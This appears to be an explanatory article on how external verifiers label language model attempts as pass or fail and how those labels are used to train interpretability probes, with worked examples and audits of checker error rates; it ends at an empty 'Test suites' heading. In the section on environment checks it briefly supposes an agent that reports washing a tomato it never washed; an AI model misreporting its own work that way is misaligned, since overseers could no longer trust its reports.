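# External verifiers as ground truth for language model task success, and their use in interpretability studies

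## What it means to test a model's internal states against a verifier

A large language model writes text by predicting one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Some of the tasks people give these models, such as maths problems and programming exercises, have right and wrong outcomes. A *verifier* is a procedure outside the model that determines whether an attempt at such a task succeeded. It may be a script that compares the final answer with a stored one, a suite of software tests, a proof checker, or a second language model acting as judge. The *verdict* is the verifier's output for one attempt, usually pass or fail.

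Interpretability researchers also use verdicts to study the computations inside these models. While a model works on a task, it computes large arrays of numbers that never appear in its text. Researchers record some of those numbers, pair them with verdicts, and test whether the numbers predict which attempts pass. A reliable predictor could be used to stop an attempt that is likely to fail or to flag an answer that a user should not trust. It might also help explain how models get tasks right or wrong, though that depends on the verifier as much as on the model.

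### One attempt, from prompt to verdict

An example of a *task* is the problem "A shop has 7 boxes of 12 pencils, and 5 of the pencils are broken. How many are intact?" The model receives the problem as a sequence of tokens, the prompt, and extends the sequence with "7 × 12 = 84, and 84 − 5 = 79. The answer is 79." That run is one *attempt*. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so another attempt at the same task may end in 89. The verifier here is a short script that extracts the last number and compares it with the stored answer, 79, so the first attempt passes and the second fails.

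Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied models that write long chains of reasoning and often reach several provisional answers on the way. They split each chain at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". A second language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then extracted the provisional answer from each piece and checked it against the true one. A single chain can therefore have several correctness labels, each tied to a particular place in the text.

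### Hidden states and probes

A language model passes every token through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token position, called a *hidden state*. OPT-6.7b, an open model, has 32 layers, so an attempt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 hidden states to choose from, each with 4,096 numbers. Many researchers use the state at the last token of the answer, since it depends on all the text before it. Some average over the whole response. Others use the state at the last token of the prompt, but this is computed before the attempt begins, so it is the same for every attempt at a given task and cannot distinguish successful attempts at that task from failed ones.

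A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a label from hidden states, while the language model itself stays fixed. The plainest version is a linear probe, usually logistic regression. For a hidden state $h$ it computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$, $b$ is a constant, and $p$ is the estimated probability of a pass. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, $h = (2, -1)$, with $w = (0.8, 0.5)$ and $b = -0.3$. Then $w \cdot h + b = 0.8$ and $p$ is about 0.69. Training adjusts the weights to lower an average penalty, which is $-\ln p$ for an attempt that passed and $-\ln(1-p)$ for one that failed. In this case a pass would cost 0.37 and a fail 1.17, so a fail would pull harder on the weights.

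The researcher then scores the probe on attempts not used to train it, because a linear probe on 4,096 numbers can fit almost any pattern of passes and fails across a few thousand attempts, including a meaningless one.

Zhang and colleagues applied this method to the last-layer state at the end of each piece of reasoning. The probe could be a small neural network, but their search over settings often selected a linear one.

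### AUROC and calibration

The usual metric for a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half.

| Attempt | Probe's score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | pass |
| B | 0.74 | pass |
| C | 0.62 | fail |
| D | 0.40 | pass |
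| E | 0.40 | fail |

Three passes and two fails make six pass-fail pairs. A and B each score above both fails, which gives four points. D scores below C and ties with E, which adds half a point. The AUROC is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75.

A probe that gave every attempt the same score would tie on every pair and get an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance. Its accuracy might still look high, because if 90% of attempts pass, always predicting "pass" is right 90% of the time. Lopsided verdicts are common. For example, most of the provisional answers that Zhang and colleagues collected from strong models were correct. AUROC is therefore the safer measure, though it matters whether the pairs come from the same task or different ones, which a later section discusses.

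AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in the table is halved, AUROC stays at 0.75, but the probe's average predicted chance of a pass falls to 31% in a set where 60% passed. The probe is then no longer *calibrated*. A predictor is calibrated if about 70% of the attempts it scores near 0.7 pass, and likewise at other scores. In real data, too, a probe can rank answers well but be poorly calibrated. Zhang and colleagues trained one probe on logic questions and tested it on AIME, a hard maths competition. It ranked answers about as well as a probe trained on AIME itself (AUROC 0.81 against 0.80), but its average gap between predicted and observed pass rates was 0.31, compared with 0.10 for the AIME-trained probe.

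### Two links, and only one that AUROC measures

In every study of this kind, the verdict has to match *intended success*, meaning what the task's designer wanted the verdict to measure, and the hidden state has to predict the verdict. A probe's AUROC is evidence only about how well the hidden state predicts the verdict.

In the pencil example, the script might accept only digits, while the model sometimes writes "seventy-nine". Failing those correct answers would be a false negative. A probe trained on these verdicts can improve its score by detecting that the model is about to spell out its number. It may also do very well on new attempts, because the same script grades them, even though part of what it detects is spelling. A false positive is the opposite error, a pass for a failed attempt. For example, the model might make two mistakes that cancel out and still arrive at 79. Whether that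 pass is an error depends on whether the designer wanted the right number or correct reasoning, and many benchmarks leave this unclear.

The test needs both an informative hidden state and a correct verifier script, and improving one does not fix the other. Choosing a better layer to probe, for example, does not correct a faulty script. Researchers who probe for code correctness tend to acknowledge that passing the tests does not guarantee that code is correct. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) describes the test suites behind its labels as a proxy for correctness and notes that tests are often incomplete.

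### Why the label comes from outside the model

A model's stated confidence is easier to collect as a label than a verifier's result, but it is another output of the same network. The model computes its words from its hidden states, so a probe that predicts stated confidence from those states shows little more than that they carry information about what the model will say. It doesn't show whether the model's answer, such as a count of pencils, is correct.

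Stated confidence is also an unreliable predictor of success. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had Anthropic's models propose answers, then asked the same models whether each answer was true and measured the probability they assigned to "True". With no worked examples in the prompt, that probability was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Calibration became reasonable with twenty examples, and larger models did better. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) used the same question as a baseline on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with less encouraging results. For one of these models, Mistral-7b-instruct, the AUROC on maths problems was 0.48, no better than chance.

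The quality of a model's self-assessment varies with the prompt, the size of the model and the subject, none of which changes the number of intact pencils. This is a reason to keep stated confidence out of the label. Stated confidence is still a good rival predictor, and a probe ought to beat it before anyone claims that hidden states add information.

### Where the practice began

The early studies attached their labels to different things, which is easy to miss when reading them together.

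Kadavath and colleagues asked models about finished answers, and also trained them to predict from the question alone whether they would get it right. For this training they labeled each question by how often the model answered it correctly. They drew 30 answers to each trivia question and compared each with the reference by string matching. If 20 were right, the question entered the training data 20 times as "I know" and 10 times as "I don't know". On new trivia questions the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864. This was not strictly a probe, because they retrained the whole model along with the added output. They also warned that the predictor might be learning how hard a question is in general. To check, they compared two models of similar ability but different training data, and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. The label can also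 count guessing as knowledge. In an example they credit to Owain Evans, a model that names random integers when asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network to predict whether a statement is true from a language model's hidden states as it processes the statement. They built most of their 6,084 labelled statements from reference tables, taking true ones such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" from a single row and making false ones by substituting a value from another row. ChatGPT wrote the general science statements, two people checked them, and the researchers dropped the 48 that either person questioned. When trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, the network averaged 71% accuracy for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B,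 where guessing gives 50%. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, gave about 54%.

The model read these sentences, though, and reading a falsehood differs from producing one. So Azaria and Mitchell also had OPT-6.7b write 245 statements, which three human judges checked by web search. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, and rose to about 70% once they tuned the cut-off on some of the new statements. Even these careful labels had weaknesses. All three judges marked as false a sentence giving Lima an average of one hour of sunshine a day, which Azaria and Mitchell point out is true in winter.

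Orgad and colleagues label each attempt, as most later work does. They ran four models on ten datasets and counted an answer as correct if the reference answer appeared in it before any wrong alternative. A manual check found this rule accurate nearly everywhere, but it produced false negatives on one dataset, so they used a language model as judge there. They also dropped attempts from which they could extract no definite answer, so that a probe could not improve its score by detecting malformed text. Their main finding was that a probe's performance depends on which token it reads. For Mistral-7b-instruct on maths, a logistic regression probe reached an AUROC of 0.74 at the last token of the response and 0.92 at the tokens of the answer itself. Probes trained on one kind of task and tested on another mostly did no better than predictions based on the model's output probabilities.

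### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe's high score may reflect the probe more than the hidden states. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to check this. The probes predicted parts of speech from the internal vectors of ELMo, an earlier language model. For the *control task*, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the tags. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, while a probe with one extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the larger one could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between a probe's two scores its *selectivity*, which was 26.0 points for the linear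 probe and 4.5 for the larger one.

Task success is not a property of single words, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, remarks that it is unclear how to extend control tasks beyond such properties. The common substitute is to shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes trained on the real labels for parity, a toy task about whether a count is odd or even, scored at least 0.9997, while those trained on shuffled labels stayed within 0.002 of the 0.5 expected from guessing.

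Azaria and Mitchell also trained their network on shuffled labels, but they measured accuracy on the training data, which was 86.4% with real labels and 62.5% with shuffled ones. They concluded that the network lacked the capacity to memorise. That conclusion seems too strong, because the network's first layer alone has over a million weights for roughly 5,000 sentences, and they trained it for only five passes over the data. Longer training might well have raised the shuffled-label accuracy to match.

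Shuffling also cannot show whether a probe detects success or something correlated with it. It breaks the link between success and the hidden states, but also the link between success and its correlates. If short attempts pass more often, a probe that detects length will comfortably beat the shuffled version. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states genuinely encode the property in question, but that inference is too strong when the property is success.

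A more careful design shuffles labels within groups. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), each hidden state is labelled by whether copying it from a chain of reasoning into another run recovered the answer. States from early in the chain did so more often, so a probe could score better just by recognising position. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels still outperformed those trained on shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

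Control tasks assume that random labels cannot already be present in the hidden states, so any success on them must come from what the probe itself learned. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption, after a prompt-based probe that had appeared selective in other tests reached 74.48% on random tags.

Even if a probe passes all of these checks, the model may not use the information the probe found. Belinkov treats this as a main limitation of probing, because researchers train the probe separately, after the model is finished, and nothing in that procedure involves how the model produces its output. For example, a hidden state could encode how familiar a maths problem looks, and familiarity could predict the verdict, without the model using that information to work out the answer. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to alter the hidden state and see what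 changes. The early experiments on grammar that Belinkov reviews gave mixed results. Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted hidden states along a probe's gradient and improved a model's handling of subject-verb agreement. Elazar and colleagues erased properties that probes could read easily, and found that the model's word predictions did not necessarily get much worse.

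## How verifiers decide that an attempt succeeded

A verifier assigns a pass or fail to a page of algebra, a software patch or the state of a simulated kitchen. Much of the published detail on how verifiers decide comes from developers who use the verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce more of whatever passes. Interpretability researchers often use the same tools and conventions.

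### Answer checkers

An answer checker extracts the final answer from an attempt, normalises it (for example by removing spaces and formatting commands) and compares it with a stored reference, without evaluating the reasoning.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give a case where the type of comparison decides the verdict. Each of seven islands has treasure with probability 1/5, independently of the others, and the task is to find the probability that exactly four have it. The reference is

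$$\binom{7}{4}\left(\frac{1}{5}\right)^4\left(\frac{4}{5}\right)^3 = \frac{35 \times 64}{78125} = \frac{448}{15625}$$

and the model answered 0.028672. The two values are equal, with no rounding. A checker that compares strings of characters rejects the answer anyway, because "0.028672" is not "448/15625". A numeric checker divides 448 by 15625, finds no difference and accepts. A checker that works with exact fractions also accepts: it reads the decimal as 28672/1000000 and cancels a factor of 64 from top and bottom. Cai and colleagues count the string checker's rejection as a false negative. That is right if the designer wanted the probability in any form, but a task that demanded a fraction would make the rejection correct.

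Numeric checkers also need a tolerance. If the model had rounded to 0.0287, its answer would be off by about 0.1%, so a checker that allows 1% would accept it and one that allows 0.01% would not. Tolerances that scale with the size of the answer can accept wrong answers to counting problems. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) mentions a checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more, as a tolerance of one part in 10,000 would.

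A checker can use symbolic algebra to compare answers that contain variables. For example, it can subtract $x^2+2x+1$ from $(x+1)^2$ and test whether the result simplifies to zero. Some equivalences depend on context that symbolic algebra doesn't take into account. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of 0.5π and 90° in a geometry problem, and of "3 hours" and "180 minutes".

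Working checkers usually combine several comparisons. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) use Math-Verify, an open-source library, to parse the answer that follows the model's reasoning. If the parsed string equals the reference, the attempt passes. Otherwise they run the library's equivalence test. They found that parsing the bare reference could change its meaning, so they first wrap it in `\boxed{}`, the formatting command that models commonly use to mark a final answer. They chose this method after examining five existing checkers and dropping two, one because it could lose the exponent when parsing $a^2$ and the other because it occasionally stalled.

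### Test suites

For programming tasks, the verifier runs the code. He et al. do this in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage. The sandbox first fails any program with invalid syntax. It then runs the tests, which may compare printed output with expected output, call a function, or execute assertions (statements that must be true). It also fails any program that uses more than 50 GB of memory.

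This sandbox can't reliably grade tasks where one input has several valid outputs. If a task asks for any shortest route through a maze, a correct program may fail because it found a different route from the one on file. The verifier's own software can also break. An earlier version of the sandbox sometimes crashed when running many tests in parallel, and returned wrong results unrelated to the code under test.

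In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, a model receives a real issue report from an open-source project and must edit the project's code to resolve it. Each task comes with one set of tests that fail on the original code and another set that pass on it. An attempt succeeds only if every test in both sets passes after the edit. The first set provides evidence that the edit resolved the issue, and the second catches edits that break something else.

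If a task requires 3 failing tests to start passing and 200 others to keep passing, an edit that fixes all 3 but breaks 1 of the 200 is marked as a fail, the same as an edit that does nothing. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, record more detail by giving each version of a program four labels: whether it parses or compiles, whether it passes the benchmark's whole test suite, whether fewer tests fail than at the start, and whether any test that used to pass now fails. The edit in the example parses, is not fully correct, is partially correct because one test fails instead of three, and causes a regression.

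### Proof checkers

Lean is a proof assistant, a system in which people or models write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language. A small program at its core, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the rules. The kernel needs no reference proof, so a valid proof can pass even if its argument is unusual.

However, as Gupta and Joshi point out, the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Somebody has to translate the original problem into that statement, and the translation may be wrong. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a careless translation of a problem about differences may be easier than the original, or false. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any conclusion follows from them and the proof is trivial.

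A failed proof check is weaker evidence than a pass. The model may have had the right idea but made a small error in Lean's syntax, and a probe trained on these verdicts would be given the same label for that attempt as for one where the model had no idea how to do the proof.

### The final state of an agent's environment

An agent is a model that acts over many steps, for example by issuing commands and reading the results. When it works in a simulated world, the verifier can inspect that world at the end of the run. *From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) uses two text-based simulations. In ALFWorld, the agent does household chores such as cleaning a tomato and putting it on the shelf next to the stove. The reward is 1 if the tomato ends up clean and on the right shelf. In ScienceWorld, the agent carries out simple experiments and gets a score between 0 and 1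 based on how many sub-goals it reached.

This kind of check does not depend on what the agent claims, so an agent that reports washing the tomato but never did fails. Nor does it depend on how the agent reached the goal, so a run full of mistakes that the agent recovered from gets the same reward as one without mistakes. Side effects count only if the goal mentions them, so a refrigerator left open probably does not matter.

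### Model judges and human graders

A model judge with a reference reads the question, the reference and the attempt, and decides whether the answers agree. It can match 180 minutes to 3 hours without a specific rule for doing so. Some judges write out their reasoning before the verdict, while others return the verdict directly. Huang and colleagues combined a judge with an answer checker, sending the judge only the attempts that the checker had rejected. This order makes sense because the checker's passes were almost always right, but the judge can only turn fails into passes, so any wrong answer the checker accepts remains a pass.

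A judge without a reference has a harder task because it must solve the problem itself or find the error in someone else's solution. Cai and colleagues used a small judge that received only the problem and the model's solution. They used it only to estimate how often their answer checker rejected correct answers, not to replace the checker's verdict. Other judges score an attempt against a rubric, a written list of criteria. In either case, the verdict depends on the judge's own ability. If a problem is too hard for the judge, its verdict may reflect how convincing the solution looks, and a judge trained similarly to the model under study may well make the same mistakes.

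Gupta and Joshi also cover rewards that need no separate judge, such as agreement with the majority of a model's own attempts, or the probability the model assigns to the reference answer. Both come from the model under study, so they are not external verdicts, and they have the same weakness as stated confidence when used in a probing study.

Human graders are too slow to label every attempt in a large study, so researchers often use them to check an automatic verifier. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o label 8,000 responses by comparing them with the reference answers, then compared its labels with human judgments on 1,000 examples. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.93. It is defined as

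$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If GPT-4o and the human graders had each passed half of the answers, $p_e$ would be 0.5 and a kappa of 0.93 would mean that they agreed on 96.5% of them. This is strong agreement, though on a fairly easy task: deciding whether an answer matches a reference is much simpler than grading a proof unaided.

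People can also notice that a task makes no sense. He and colleagues asked human evaluators to inspect a few hundred maths problems from their training data. Some were unanswerable, such as "Which number is greater than 0.7", which has no list of options. Yet a model had produced the stored answer to these problems at least once in 16 attempts. The researchers suggest that the model had trained on similar examples or that the answers were easy to guess. An answer checker would pass those attempts, and it is unclear what a probe trained on such passes would detect.

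### Choices that define success

Two verifiers of the same kind can disagree about an attempt because they handle awkward outputs differently. These choices change what the label means, but papers often mention them only in an appendix or a prompt template.

**Which answer counts.** Gupta and Joshi report that the method of extracting the answer can by itself change scores on MATH, a standard benchmark, by up to 10 points. Models often give more than one answer. On the treasure problem, for example, a model might first write 448/15625, then recalculate without counting the ways to choose four islands and end with 64/78125. Cai and colleagues take the last boxed expression, so this attempt would fail. It would pass under Orgad and colleagues' rule, because the reference answer comes before the wrong one. *CoSineVerifier* (2025) treats a switch from a right answer to a wrong one as a distinct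 type of error. *AutoVerifier* (2026), which compares only the final answer region, either rejects such an attempt or abstains. If a researcher reads the hidden state at the first answer but labels it by the last one, the probe's score will suffer even if the state is informative.

He et al. trained one of their models with an initial limit of about 8,000 tokens, which cut off many responses before they reached an answer. They tried leaving these responses out of the training signal, but found no lasting benefit and went back to counting them as failures. Doing so also encouraged shorter responses, which is useful in training. In a probing study, however, the "fail" label then covers both wrong answers and responses that were too long, so a probe can do well by detecting long responses. Limits on time, memory or the number of steps an agent may take have the same effect.

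**Abstentions.** *SCI-Verifier* (2025) tells its judge to grade responses as correct, incorrect, or in a third category for incomplete responses, repetitive responses and refusals. A response that gives an answer and then negates it at the end counts as a refusal. *CoSineVerifier* lists refusals among its errors. A study that needs two labels has to count responses in the third category as failures or drop them. If refusals count as failures, a probe can raise its score by detecting that the model is about to decline. If researchers drop them, as Orgad and colleagues dropped attempts with no definite answer, the result applies only to attempts that gave one. *CoSineVerifier* also has a category for defective questions or references, and those cases should probably not count against the model.

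**Partial credit.** When a question has several parts, *SCI-Verifier* requires all of them to match, so an answer that gives only one of two roots is marked wrong. ScienceWorld gives credit for sub-goals, so someone must choose a threshold to turn a score such as 0.75 into a pass or a fail. Moving the threshold changes the base rate of success and may also change what distinguishes passing attempts from failing ones. At a low threshold, the difference may be whether the agent found the right room, and at a high one, whether it finished the experiment.

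### Labels for earlier steps

A verifier usually gives one verdict, at the end of an attempt, while the model computes hidden states at every token. Researchers studying the middle of an attempt therefore have to decide how to label those states. The table shows an invented attempt at the treasure problem, divided into three parts, that ends with the right answer.

| Part of the attempt | Final verdict copied back | Provisional answer judged | Share of 10 continuations that pass |
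|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forgets the factor of 35, gets 64/78125 | pass | fail | 0.6 |
| 2. Notices the mistake, gets 448/15625 | pass | pass | 0.9 |
| 3. Rechecks the answer and stops | pass | pass | 1.0 |

*Copying the verdict back* to each step takes the least work. A passing label then means that the step belongs to an attempt that eventually passed, which is why part 1 gets a pass despite its wrong answer. Kaur and colleagues object that this hides where an attempt went wrong. In one of their ALFWorld examples, the agent had to put a roll of paper next to the toilet. It went to the toilet and searched the shelves, then tried to get the roll from a drawer that did not exist, and failed. Copying the verdict back would mark the early steps as failures even though they were sensible. The labels can still be used to forecast the outcome, but near the start of an attempt the forecast may reflect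 little more than the difficulty of the task.

*Judging each intermediate answer* gives labels that can change as the reasoning proceeds. Zhang and colleagues, who used Gemini 2.0 Flash for this, merged each stretch of reasoning that contained no answer with the nearest stretch that did. They also kept only those logic questions that had a single correct option, so that Gemini could extract answers reliably. The label at the end of a stretch means that the answer just given matches the reference. In a further experiment, they labelled every paragraph by the next provisional answer, so the label means that the next answer will match. A paragraph with a correct equation can therefore be labelled a fail because of an error two paragraphs later.

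*Running the tests after every edit* suits coding agents. Silva and colleagues saved and evaluated the program each time the agent changed it, then applied that version's labels to every token the agent generated until the next edit. Tokens before the first edit received the original program's labels. A pass label means that the current code passes the full test suite, which may differ from what the model has worked out. For example, SWE-bench tasks begin with failing tests, so an agent that has understood the bug but is still reading files is labeled as failing. To study what the agent is about to do, they also trained probes to predict the label up to 50 steps later.

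These labels rarely change. The median run had 52 steps and only two edits. Silva and colleagues collected 22.4 million hidden states but only 79,480 edits, so even counting the original versions, more than 200 states on average share each version's labels. The data therefore contain far fewer independent labels than hidden states. They kept all runs at the same task on the same side of the training-test split, so that a probe is not tested on near-copies of its training examples.

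*Sampling continuations* estimates how promising a position is. Kaur and colleagues stopped at a step $t$, let the agent continue from there $N$ times, and averaged the final rewards:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(\tau_t, e^{(i)})$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the run up to step $t$, $e^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th continuation, and $r$ is the reward for the two together. For the last step, $r_t$ is the actual reward. In ALFWorld, $r_t$ is the share of continuations that succeed, but in ScienceWorld it is the average partial credit, so 0.5 could mean that half the continuations finished and the rest earned nothing, or that all of them earned half credit.

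The score measures how well the agent tends to do from that position, not whether the last step was correct. It is still high after a blunder that the agent usually recovers from, and low after a sound step in a very hard task. Before the first step, the score is the agent's average reward on the task, much like the rate of correct answers that Kadavath and colleagues used to label questions. Changes in the score within a run, such as the rise from 0.6 to 0.9 in the table, are more informative about individual steps, but they are noisy. With ten continuations and a true success rate of 0.6, the standard error of the score is about 0.15. The method also takes a lot of compute, since running ten continuations from each of ten steps adds a hundred runs for one attempt.

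Kaur and colleagues turned these scores into two labels using conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares a new case with a calibration set. Suppose the set holds 19 successful steps and 19 failing ones, and a new step scores 0.6. If 5 of the successful steps scored 0.6 or lower, the p-value for success is (5 + 1) / (19 + 1) = 0.30. If none of the failing steps scored 0.6 or higher, the p-value for failure is (0 + 1) / (19 + 1) = 0.05. Their cut-off is 0.1, so the step is plausible as a success but not as a failure, and it is labelled "success". If two failing steps had scored 0.6 or higher, the p-value for failure would be 0.15 and the step would get neither label.

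This procedure limits each kind of labelling error to 10%, provided that new steps resemble the calibration steps and that the researchers sorted the calibration steps correctly into successes and failures. Leaving ambiguous steps unlabelled probably also makes the probe's task easier, because the remaining steps are those whose success or failure is easiest to predict.

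## How often verifiers are wrong

A wrongly accepted answer is recorded as a pass like any other, so the verdicts alone do not reveal the verifier's mistakes. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show mathematically that developers using reinforcement learning with a fixed verifier generally cannot detect accepted errors from what they observe during training. They need separate audits of correctness to find them. Probing studies that use verdicts as labels have much the same problem, and researchers must compare a sample of those labels with a more reliable standard to learn how accurate they are.

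Auditors set that standard by using human graders or a stronger model, running more tests, or constructing cases where they know the right verdict in advance. Each method misses certain errors.

### One set of errors, several rates

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts, of which 600 succeed, and a verifier accepts 540 of the successes and 20 of the failures. The verifier has made 60 false negatives and 20 false positives. An auditor could report these errors in any of the following ways.

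| Rate | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | rejected successes / all successes = 60/600 | 10% |
| Recall | accepted successes / all successes = 540/600 | 90% |
| False positive rate | accepted failures / all failures = 20/400 | 5% |
| Precision | accepted successes / all acceptances = 540/560 | 96% |
| Wrong share of rejections | rejected successes / all rejections = 60/440 | 14% |
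| False negatives per attempt | rejected successes / all attempts = 60/1,000 | 6% |

The same 60 false negatives give a rate of 10%, 14% or 6%, depending on the denominator. Published audits use all three denominators, and people who cite them sometimes confuse one rate with another.

### Answer checkers

Huang and colleagues tested three widely used rule-based checkers against the GPT-4o labels described in the previous section. On responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, all three had precision above 99%. Their recall averaged 0.86, so they rejected about one correct answer in seven. Recall fell to 0.78 on Skywork-OR1, a harder set of maths problems, and below 0.6 on general science questions.

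A checker with 99% precision can accept more than 1% of wrong answers. If 80% of the responses are correct and recall is 0.86, it accepts about 3.5% of the wrong ones, which is still low. But the audit used GPT-4o to judge correctness by comparing each response with the stored reference, so it misses the checker's mistakes when the reference itself is wrong.

Xu and colleagues, who developed a small verifier called TinyV, audited 226,000 responses that a checker had rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, 38.5% of them were correct. Most of these errors came from differences in language, formatting or notation. Calculating the false negative rate, which is the share of correct responses that were rejected, also requires knowing how many correct responses the checker accepted. For example, if a checker accepts 800 correct responses and rejects 200 responses, 38.5% of the rejections is 77,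 and the false negative rate is 77/877, or 9%. If it accepts 200 correct responses and rejects 800 responses, the rate is 308/508, or 61%.

Cai and colleagues describe the figure correctly in their text but call it a false negative rate in a caption. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) repeats this error.

The share of rejections that are wrong also varies a lot between datasets. Huang and colleagues ran a baseline that guesses at random whether responses rejected by one checker were correct. Its "correct" guesses were right 17% of the time on average, which is roughly the share of those responses that were actually correct. The figure was 7% on one dataset and 24% on another, both well below 38.5%.

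Xin's own audit needs no grader because Xin rewrote reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or leaving a fraction unreduced. Any checker that rejects a rewritten answer has therefore produced a false negative. The audit covered 4,990 reference answers, of which Xin made up 2,000 to represent rare forms such as sets and intervals, and it produced 307,420 verdicts from four checkers.

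| Checker | Equivalent variants accepted | Variants that got any verdict | Accepted, without the made-up answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Cascade: string, then numeric, then symbolic | 87.3% | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% | 84.1% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | 57.5% |

The bottom two rows show Math-Verify with different settings, and the two configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the variants. He and colleagues also built their checker on Math-Verify. Readers therefore need to know the settings as well as the library to understand how a paper's labels were determined.

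Whitespace and punctuation account for 93.0% of the failures when Math-Verify parses LaTeX and 74.1% when it parses plain expressions. The checker sometimes accepts an expression but rejects the same expression followed by a full stop. A few lines of code to clean up the answer before the comparison would probably prevent many of these errors.

The cascade, by contrast, never rejected an equivalent variant it judged, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent variants because it could not parse them. A study that records missing verdicts as fails would turn all of these into false negatives, while one that drops them would lose some kinds of answer entirely. In Xin's audit, the cascade gave no verdict on any of the sets.

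The headline spread from 53.8% to 95.2% deserves some caution. Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of answer it claims to handle, so the four rates are based on different numbers of variants, from 22,953 to 31,266, although Xin describes the inputs as identical. Leaving out the made-up answers shrinks the spread from 41 points to 31 and makes the top two checkers change places, though Xin writes that it preserves the ordering.

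More importantly, real models don't produce full stops, newlines and unreduced fractions in the same proportions as Xin's test set. So although the audit is good evidence about which forms of answer cause errors, it is weak evidence about how many errors a given study has. A model that always writes its answers in the expected form could have a lower false negative rate than any in the table, even though Xin calls the result a lower bound on the rate for real outputs.

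To look for false positives, Xin changed answers by one. Three of the checkers rejected every changed answer. The cascade accepted all 206 whose reference was 10,000 or more and none of the 1,081 below that, because of the scaled tolerance described earlier. Its overall false positive rate was 16.0%, but that rate depends mostly on how many large numbers were in the sample. Such errors might be absent from a study of school arithmetic but common in one of counting problems.

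Checker errors also cluster by task. In a separate study of outputs from Qwen2.5 models, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, Xin measured how far a checker's failures agreed across eight attempts at the same problem. The intraclass correlation was 0.53, where 0 would mean that errors fall independently and 1 that the checker errs on all eight attempts or none. A standard formula gives the number of independent observations that $m$ correlated ones are worth:

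$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.53} \approx 1.7$$

Auditing eight attempts at one problem gives less information about the checker's error rate than auditing single attempts at two different problems. Part of the correlation between checker errors on the same problem may come from difficulty that all attempts share. But a problem whose answer is an interval, for instance, could plausibly cause the same formatting trouble every time.

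### Wrong reference answers

If the stored answer is wrong, a checker that compares answers perfectly will still reject correct attempts and accept any attempt with the same wrong answer.

The error rate depends on the dataset. Gupta and Joshi cite findings that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, are wrong, as are about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of human judgments on individual steps of mathematical reasoning. Zhu and Kang (2026) found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of tasks that ask for a database query. They also built a set of labels meant to be wrong from model answers that had been marked incorrect, but 16.4% of those answers were correct, because either the reference was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

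An audit that assumes the reference answer is correct cannot find errors in it. Xin's method has the same limitation because it starts from the reference answer and assumes it is correct. Finding these errors requires solving the problem again, which may be slow and expensive for the hard problems that researchers most want to use.

### Test suites

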